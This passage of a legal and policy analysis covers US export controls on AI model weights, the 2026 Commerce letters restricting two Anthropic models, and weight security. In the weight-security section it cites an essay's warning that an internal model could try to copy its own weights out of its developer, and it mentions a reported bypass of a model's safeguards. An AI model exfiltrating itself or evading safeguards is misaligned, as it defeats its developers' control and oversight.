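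Most cases would fall between these two, because a general-purpose model can do both jobs and the provider may be unable to tell which one the customer intends. Mondaq's alert says that training a model for a Chinese company was not in itself a violation, but it interprets the statement as making such a request a red flag that the provider would have to investigate before going ahead. Red flag 28 in the Diffusion Rule had also required providers to question customers, but about whether they planned to export the weights, which was easier to establish.

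The policy statement was narrower than 4E091 in two other ways. It concerned only companies based in arms-embargoed countries, so it did not cover an Indian or Brazilian customer. It was also about chips and services used in training, so it had little relevance to a US developer that had already trained a model at home and wanted to send the weights abroad.

In its guidance on Chinese chips, BIS stated that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, were probably made with US technology in violation of the EAR, and that using them anywhere "risks violating" the regulations. It regarded them as subject to US jurisdiction and as matching entry 3A090, the same conditions that section 734.9(l) set for the chips used to train a foreign model. If BIS was right about Huawei, a closed Chinese model trained entirely on Ascend chips could also fall under 4E091, a control that BIS had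 just decided not to enforce.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS intended to amend the regulations. The Federal Register (2025) links the Diffusion Rule to an item on the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion." BIS did not publish a rescission rule that year. Until it published one, the regulations still required a license for covered weights, and the only change was Kessler's instruction to his enforcement officials.

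The instruction mattered because models had begun to cross the threshold. The regulations still required a license for a US developer to send a covered model's weights to an Indian company in September 2025, and BIS would by default have refused one. BIS had told its officials to take no action, so the risk of a penalty was small. But the government generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case, and a later administration could have decided to pursue one over the 2025 export. The developer would then have cited the announcement in its defense, probably with some success, since agencies rarely punish conduct they have publicly said they will tolerate.

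A more cautious developer could have stayed within License Exception AIA, which also remained in the regulations, and met its security conditions for storage. The compliance date for those conditions, 15 January 2026, passed while BIS was not enforcing the rule. According to Mondaq's alert, BIS promised not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May 2025, which read literally did not include the storage conditions. But those conditions mattered only to exporters that needed the exception, and none needed it while BIS was not enforcing the license requirement.

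Law firms wrote mostly about chips. Mondaq's alert lists the weights control among the rule's provisions, but its practical advice is to follow the older chip controls, which remained in effect, and to confirm with suppliers of Chinese chips that BIS had authorized the chips' production and sale.

This was correct as a description of enforcement, but the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement had overwritten part of the older text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore says that the November 2026 rule "restores" the earlier country requirements. Morrison Foerster also says it was unclear after May 2025 whether the parts of the Diffusion Rule that had codified older BIS guidance were still valid.

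By late 2026 some lawyers no longer mentioned the worldwide requirement when they described the law. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that before the November rule, exporters needed licenses to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. BIS had applied the regulations this way, but their text still required a license for every country.

In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft replacement rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. A week earlier, the department had said it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous." In June it restricted two Anthropic models by letter.

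### What BIS removed in November 2026

On 15 November 2026, BIS announced the rule that deleted 4E091, titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors." The rule took effect four days later, when the Federal Register published it. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. BIS (2026) described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this description as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

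Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091, section 734.9(l) on models trained abroad, License Exception AIA, and the authorization for vetted data centers as the main provisions BIS removed. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, adds red flag 28, the regional stability requirement for weights, and the definition of "model weights." If Gayed's list is correct, BIS removed every instruction to exporters in the weights control.

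BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips. Morrison Foerster reports that these include the extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, section 734.9(h), to every destination. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with US technology is therefore still subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but training a model on that chip in France no longer brings the model under US jurisdiction.

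The deletion also reversed the treatment of countries such as Brazil, for which the Diffusion Rule had been stricter on weights than on chips. Under the November rule, chips for companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a license unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS cited the risk that buyers in these countries would divert the chips. An American developer needs no license under 4E091 to send the weights of its best closed model to a Brazilian company.

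BIS's press release for the rule mentions neither weights nor the Diffusion Rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced," and Holland & Knight calls the formal rescission consistent with BIS's earlier statements. Because the Diffusion Rule had not been enforced, the deletion changed little for exporters in November 2026. The lack of enforcement does not show whether closed weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the question BIS had tried to answer when it created the entry.

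Gayed's own reason for the removal is that the control on weights, which he calls "a classic central-planning overreach", drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers of non-American hardware. But a government that turns to other suppliers because it cannot buy enough American chips is reacting to the chip quotas, and removing the quotas would have met that complaint without removing 4E091.

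### How the new chip rule deals with models

The central provision of the November rule is a new EAR section, 744.24. It requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to or for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit applies to one data center or to several that operate as a single system. National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s would exceed it. The Diffusion Rule had let a customer receive more than twice as much processing power each year without a license.

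The data center also needs a license if it starts renting that much capacity to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. A data center that already provided "significant" capacity to such companies has until 17 February 2027 to get one.

A limit on rented chips also limits the models a tenant can train. At the rate assumed earlier for H100s, 757 of them would take about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, and about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek's V3. The rule therefore makes it impractical for a Chinese company to train a model above the old 4E091 threshold on chips rented without a license from one foreign data center, but the company could still train much smaller models that may be very capable.

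The preamble extends the control to models that others train for D:5 companies. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter can need a license if it has reason to know that a data center serves a customer from outside the D:5 countries that is training models for a D:5 company, helping to train them, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company." Suppose a Singaporean company rents 2,000 H100s in Japan, trains a model and delivers the weights to a company in Beijing. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Singaporean company would have needed a license to deliver the weights if the model was closed and had reached the threshold. Under the November rule, the license requirement applies to whoever supplies the chips or changes their use, regardless of how many operations the training took.

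The word "providing" could cover more than delivering weights. A company that gives a Chinese customer access through an API also provides a model in the ordinary sense, and so perhaps does a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download. BIS had carefully distinguished these cases in the Diffusion Rule, but the quoted passage contains no such distinctions. A chip supplier would have to learn both who its customer's customers are and what they do with their models. If a foreign data center does not supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

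In the November rule, BIS uses "super intelligence" (SI) where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence." Holland & Knight describes 4E091 as a control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights," although the entry referred to an artificial intelligence model. The new term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than people. For example, BIS defines commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers, as "SI tools," and it exempts data centers that provide computing power to Chinese companies solely for those systems.

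WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to regulate remote access in this way. The rule departs from BIS's earlier guidance on cloud computing, and BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. Congress has not passed the bill. The control on weights did not have this weakness in its simplest application, because a developer that sends a file from California to Brazil has exported it under the ordinary meaning of the regulations.

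BIS also claims that a 2023 chip control already covered some of these rentals. In its view, exporters have needed a license since then if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. It told companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. A provider that took the May 2025 announcement as permission to rent chips to Chinese developers could now face a claim under the 2023 control, which the announcement did not change.

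The table compares the text of the Diffusion Rule with that of the November rule for four transactions. Each transaction involves a closed model above the old threshold and no prohibited recipient or military use.

| Transaction | Diffusion Rule | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US developer sends weights to a Brazilian company | License for the weights, with a presumption of denial | No license for the weights |
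| A Chinese company trains a model on US-controlled chips in Japan and takes the weights home | License for the weights, with a presumption of denial | No license for the weights; license for the chips if capacity exceeds the limit |
| A Singaporean company trains a model on such chips in Japan and gives the weights to a Chinese company | License for the weights, with a presumption of denial | No license for the weights; license for the chips if capacity exceeds the limit |
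| A Chinese company trains a model in a US data center and takes the weights home | License for the weights, with a presumption of denial | No license for the weights or the chips |

The last case shows the clearest gap between the two rules. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 applies to exports, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent far more than 758 H100s in Texas without triggering the section. Under 4E091, it would have needed a license to take the finished weights to China. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS could close the gap in a later version by restricting such rentals or controlling the weights again.

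## Control by letter in June 2026

In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations but BIS was not enforcing it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before making its Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 models available to foreigners. He withdrew the requirement 18 days later but reserved the right to bring it back.

### How an is-informed letter works

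Part 744 of the EAR controls exports according to who will receive an item and what they will do with it. Several of its sections let BIS inform a company that it needs a license for specified transactions, even if the control list does not require one. BIS usually does this in an "is-informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it and takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment.

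BIS had mostly used these letters for chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing broader public restrictions. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and sales resumed after the government reversed its position in July. According to the National Law Review, the only public record of that letter is Nvidia's securities filing.

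Letters also involve fewer officials than licenses do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal approval from the other departments that review license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

### The letters of 12, 26 and 30 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected partners and Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, after officials learned of a reported way around Fable's safeguards, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to have a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever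 located", including through deemed exports to foreign nationals in the United States.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and describes it as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Lutnick's sentence required a license and did not forbid access outright, but the immediate effect was the same because Anthropic had no license. The company disabled both models for every customer that evening. According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, it did so because it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. American users therefore lost access too, although the letter did not restrict them.

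The two sides disagreed about whether the letter had been necessary. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials may have made the earlier request by telephone.

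Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter's terms. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

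Mythos came back before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. It went only to organizations the government had approved, which Anthropic described as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable was for the general public, and the government was concerned about whether its safeguards worked.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "a license is no longer required" for either. Anthropic said that evening that it would begin restoring access the next day (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and Fable returned on 1 July.

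Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the third letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

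S&P Global later described the reversal as partial, and the National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions. That limit could not have come from the license requirement, because Lutnick had withdrawn it for both models. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected partners before the first letter, and it had since promised to work with the government on releases.

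### Emerging technology and military intelligence

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the first letter. One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

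Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had completed the statute's interagency and public notice process, in section 4817(b)(2)(B), before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony suggests that it had not. If it had not, Commerce would have to show that an interim control does not need that process.

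It is also unclear whether a model is "technology". ECRA defines technology as including information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. A chip design fits easily because a manufacturer needs it to make the chip. Mondaq's article points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Mythos or Fable was necessary. The EAR's definition contains the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone used the word for systems like these.

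Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible. He regards weights as the clearest case of technology, and suggests that some of a model's answers could also qualify if they help someone use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. It would then not matter whether the user receives the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone use.

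The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes. Mondaq's article accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk, but finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require a license for every foreign person.

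Commerce could answer that diversion can start in any country, as BIS argued when it required a worldwide license for weights in 2025. That argument would justify checking a Canadian company that might resell access to a Chinese agency. It is weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the company could supervise.

### Access as an export

Both grounds allowed Commerce to restrict ordinary users only if letting someone use a model counts as an export. The sentence quoted from the first letter could be read as covering only copies of the models. But Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick's second letter as deciding to "permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, and he then removed the license requirement for "exports" to those partners. He was therefore treating access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier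 opinions on cloud computing and its approach in the Diffusion Rule.

For a foreign user inside the United States, the question is whether the developer has "released" technology. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. BIS does not treat sharing object code as a release of the source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it.

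Commerce's best reply would be that a foreign developer could distill a model by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, given how the EAR treat object code. Even if it did, it would apply much better to a customer who sends questions in bulk than to one who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Rozenshtein and Mondaq's article both cite the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS power over remote access. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubtful point, so the bill is not conclusive evidence.

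Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. The exclusion would not have covered the weights, which Anthropic had never released. But if using Fable counts as receiving it, Anthropic had met part of the test for publication by making Fable available to anyone willing to pay. The company would still have had to show that customers could freely pass on what they received. Mythos would not have qualified because only selected partners could use it.

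Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. One of its arguments, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, was that no export classification covers access to models hosted in the cloud. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. This may have left the judge with little to decide, since courts generally do not rule on orders that have ended. Legion could respond that Lutnick had kept the right to impose the same requirement again.

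### The letter and 4E091

Lutnick does not appear to have relied on 4E091. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the provisions he cited, and the list includes no ECCN. The law firms and news organizations that describe the letter do not mention 4E091 as a ground for it either.

A classification under 4E091 was an unlikely basis, probably because it would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted. 4E091 covered copies of the weights, not use through an API, and BIS had exempted the permanent foreign staff of US companies. Commerce would also have had to show that each model had reached 10^26 training operations. Harvard Law Review gave a different reason, that BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but 4E091 was still in the regulations.

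If the models had reached the threshold, Anthropic already formally needed a license or an exception to send their weights abroad. The letter would then have also required a license for access, including by Anthropic's own staff, and removed License Exception AIA for storage in places such as Ireland.

### Listing and letter compared

The table compares 4E091, as BIS wrote it in January 2025, with Lutnick's first letter.

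| | 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | The weights of any closed model that met the definition | Two named models, including access to them |
| Trigger | At least 10^26 training operations, with exclusions based on published models | A judgment that the models might reach foreign military intelligence |
| Notice and comment | Published rule, with comments afterwards | Private letter, with no comments |
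| Exceptions | License Exception AIA for recipients based in the United States and 18 allies | None at first; from 26 June, approved organizations could use Mythos 5 |
| Foreign employees | Exemption for permanent staff of US and allied companies | License required, even for Anthropic's own staff |
| Speed | 120 days to comply | Immediate |
| Customers abroad | Could use any model through an API, and could read the rules for holding weights | Lost access the same day, with no published conditions for its return |

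Companies had no opportunity to comment in advance on either control. But once BIS published the Diffusion Rule, any company could read it, find its gaps and plan for the compliance date. The first letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

Under the 2025 rule, a hypothetical Indian engineer on Anthropic's permanent staff in California could have worked with the weights without a license. From 12 June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a license even to let her use the finished models. The second letter would have let her use Mythos again but not Fable, and the third removed the remaining restriction. Rozenshtein warned that such controls on employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

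A control based on a judgment about capability can cover a dangerous model below the 10^26 threshold, but it raises the question of how the government treats similar models. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the abilities that officials complained about. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for such controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic was right, foreign users could still get the same help from its competitors. The House members asked Commerce whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether open-weight models had the same abilities.

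The main difference for customers abroad was how suddenly they could lose a service. A French company reading the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 could have concluded that its API access was safe, but in June 2026 it lost the two models without warning. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron said that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, this would harm the economies building on American AI and the American companies. Spencer Fane advised customers to write contracts that cover sudden government restrictions and to have a substitute model ready.

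### The case for letters

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives the government's case from an export lawyer's point of view. Export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, and she argues that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to cover. A letter lets officials act on a specific danger within hours, without first writing a definition that fits every developer.

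Acting quickly matters less for a model on the developer's own servers than for weights that are about to go abroad. But a delay of 120 days would still have been risky, because an attacker could use a model to find software flaws and do lasting damage in a few days.

The letter would be easier to defend if officials had learned something new after Fable's release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its deployment. If so, officials could have objected before the release. The report they received afterward may have changed their assessment, but Commerce did not publish the evidence.

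Kessler defended the letter at the July hearing, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said the technical assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Letters also strengthen the government's position in negotiations with other developers. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company take part. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, though the company said this should not become the long-term default.

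### The case against letters

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but others without that interest made it too. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said the order failed to adhere to the rule of law. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

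The law firm Spencer Fane found the same problem in the third letter, even though that letter ended the controls. Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's commitments did not bind other developers. The firm thought the threat of criminal penalties made the voluntary process coercive in practice, despite a statement in the executive order that it created no mandatory licensing.

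These objections are strongest against using letters as the regular method. In an emergency, a private letter could be a reasonable first step if the government soon followed it with public criteria, as it often had for chips. Mondaq's article suggests doing this through ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet placed in a permanent entry. BIS could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, and every developer could check its models against them. Writing those characteristics would take longer than sending a letter, and BIS would face the problems of choosing capability tests, which it had avoided in 4E091 by counting operations.

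By November 2026 BIS had issued no general standard of this kind for models. BIS presented its new remote-access rule that month as a measure about chips and servers, so the rule did not give developers a test for when a foreign customer's use of a model would need a license. The administration had not given up the method. In October, Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls can keep AI developers in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

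## Enforcing a control on a file that can be copied

BIS put chips and model weights under the same regulations, but somebody has to ship a chip, while anyone with access to a file can duplicate it. The argument for listing weights despite this has four premises:

1. Whoever possesses the weights has the model's capabilities.
2. The government can license lawful transfers.
3. The government and developers can prevent, detect or deter unlawful transfers.
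4. The capabilities do not reach the same people by another route.

A premise may also hold only in part. The control would then delay some recipients or raise their costs without stopping them.

### What a recipient can do with the file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the starting point for research on this subject, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND focused on weights because they combine everything that makes an advanced model expensive, namely the data, the training methods and the computing power. The computing power reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who obtains the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thought a recipient might be able to infer the architecture from the structure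 of the weights, and it estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

The weights of a model with 10^12 parameters can fit on a pocket-sized drive. They take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and quantizing them to half a byte per parameter shrinks the file to about 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Running the model takes more equipment, because the weights normally have to fit in the chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte version would fill 25 of them. In practice it would need about 32, because the chips also have to hold the calculations in progress. The 500-gigabyte version fits on one server with eight H100s.

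That would be enough for a small group but not for a national service. At the rate assumed earlier for training, one H100 would produce at most about 200 tokens per second from a dense model of this size, enough for four users at 50 tokens per second each. A service for 100,000 simultaneous users would need about 25,000 chips. Chip controls would therefore limit large-scale use of a copied model much more than use by a small group. The Diffusion Rule itself allowed about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, roughly 50 times what the larger version needs.

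A recipient also needs engineers, because free software for running large models is written for published architectures and someone would have to adapt it to a secret one. A government or a technology company could do this easily, but a terrorist group could find it harder.

A recipient of copied weights gets one version of the model, but not the developer's next version or the methods for building it. The copy's advantage over freely available models also shrinks as those models improve. These limits matter to a commercial rival, which needs to keep up with the frontier, but much less if the danger is a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the file keeps that ability as it ages.

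### Licensing the companies that hold weights

Few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projects about 10 such models by 2026, which implies even fewer developers, so BIS could know each developer by name and examine each proposed transfer. Chips are harder to follow because they pass through distributors, server manufacturers and resellers, any of which might sell to a smuggler.

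Developers of closed models also want much of what the regulator wants. An export control reduces a chipmaker's sales, but a closed developer earns money by keeping its weights and selling access, and RAND points out that companies have always had a commercial reason to protect them. The developer is therefore unlikely to seek many transfers that BIS would refuse. This makes the control easy to administer, but a license requirement would mostly forbid transfers that developers were not planning to make.

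However, there are more copies of the weights than there are developers. RAND considered five settings where a company may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service through an API, and installation at another organization that runs the model itself. Developers also offer their models through other companies' cloud platforms, which can put more copies in more buildings. If the number of models above the threshold grows as fast as Epoch expects, individual review would take much more work.

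Each authorized recipient also adds a place from which the weights can leak. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone had irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks apparently came from people or organizations that had received the weights from the developer, not from a break-in. These cases support making a license depend on how the recipient will store the file.

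### Why the burden falls on the developer

Weights can leave the country over the internet, usually encrypted, without passing an inspection point, whereas a customs officer can open a crate of chips, compare the contents with the paperwork and seize them.

Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of chips, because an intruder who copies the weights leaves the original in place. The only sign may be an entry in the developer's logs. Since nobody can reliably recover a copy afterward, the developer has to prevent or interrupt the transfer.

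The developer's main advantage is the size of the file. RAND assumed that a model of several terabytes would be easier to protect than a small file, because the developer can watch for large transfers and limit how fast data leaves. The 2025 rule's storage conditions used the same idea. But if the limit is set so that copying a model's two-terabyte version takes six months, copying its 500-gigabyte version would take about six and a half weeks. An operator therefore has to base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model.

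RAND defined five security levels (SL) according to the attackers a system could probably stop, and listed measures that each would require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, controlled access to sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
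| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Dedicated devices for weights, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their ordinary operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data, which BIS made a condition of storage, work without harming legitimate use.

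BIS's conditions for storing weights abroad combined measures from SL3, such as dedicated devices, with FedRAMP High from SL4. They did not meet SL4, which also calls for four independent layers of security and for "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip processes it.

### How secure developers are

Developers do not publish enough for outsiders to check which level they have reached, so the only available assessments are company statements and informed estimates. In May 2025 Anthropic reported new measures to protect its weights from non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for certain actions. Lisa Thiergart, in her talk *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate.

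*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts leading developers broadly at SL3. It finds some SL4 measures at Anthropic, although the company enforced its limits on outgoing data through the network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement. If these estimates are right, developers can probably stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. This is a serious weakness for an export control aimed largely at China, because a state that cannot get a license is also the kind of attacker most likely to succeed in stealing the weights.

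The level of security a developer needs may also be rising. The same essay argues that AI is speeding up attacks, and reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Its main concern is models that companies use only internally, some of which have no safeguards. It warns that such a model could itself try to copy its weights out of the company, in which case the threat of prosecution would not be a deterrent.

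The essay also lists known lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, and in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more serious failure. A few contractors at data-labeling companies gained unauthorized access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without filters that blocked dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had taken any weights.

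The Mythos incident is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects weights, because stealing a file and misusing an account require different kinds of access. It does illustrate why possession matters, since Anthropic could end the contractors' access when it found out but could not have stopped them from using the weights if they had copied them.

### What a listing adds when thieves ignore it

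A foreign intelligence service that steals weights by breaking into a developer's network would ignore a license requirement. The theft is already a crime under computer-crime and trade-secret law, whether or not the weights are on a control list. A listing mainly affects people who would otherwise be free to send the weights abroad, including the developer. Trade-secret law does not stop an owner from selling its own secret, so without a listing a developer can sell a copy to most foreign buyers.

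Under ECRA, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent. These penalties give a company's managers a reason to ask who will receive a file, and they can deter employees who would have to face them. An employee who knowingly carries listed weights to an unauthorized recipient abroad can face an export charge even if prosecutors cannot prove that the file was a trade secret. The penalties would have little effect on a spy who expects protection from a foreign government.

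The EAR also require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. For weights, these records could show who received a copy and when. If a model leaked, investigators could use them to narrow down where the leak began. The records would be less useful for a copy stolen inside the United States, because the developer's ordinary internal copying is not an export.

BIS can also make a license conditional on security. It can set requirements before a transfer, ask for outside audits and revoke the license if the recipient fails to comply. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven US security regulation systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such systems need a capable institution, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance and means of enforcement, and that security gaps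 are more frequent when one of these is weak. An export license can supply the requirements, audits and penalties if BIS has enough qualified staff to oversee them.

Security requirements need to cover every copy of a model's weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one. Mitch and colleagues considered requiring AI developers to meet security standards in order to sell to the federal government. They warned that this would reach only companies that wanted federal business, and that strict standards could discourage companies from taking part. An export license has the same limitation, because a developer can avoid its conditions by keeping its weights in the United States.

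For broad coverage, Mitch and colleagues describe a law that would require every developer of high-risk models to meet security standards designed to resist attacks by states, with inspections and government attempts to break in. They expected this option to provide the most security and place the greatest burden on industry. It would address theft more directly than 4E091 did, but it would not restrict developers from selling their weights abroad.

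### Distillation

A foreign developer can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on answers from the stronger model (the teacher). The teacher can also score the student's attempts for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, only questions and answers cross the border, so a license requirement for the teacher's weights does not apply. Under the synthetic-data note in 4E091, the compute used to train the teacher could count toward the student's total. But the student would no longer be controlled if its developer published its weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have often done with their models.

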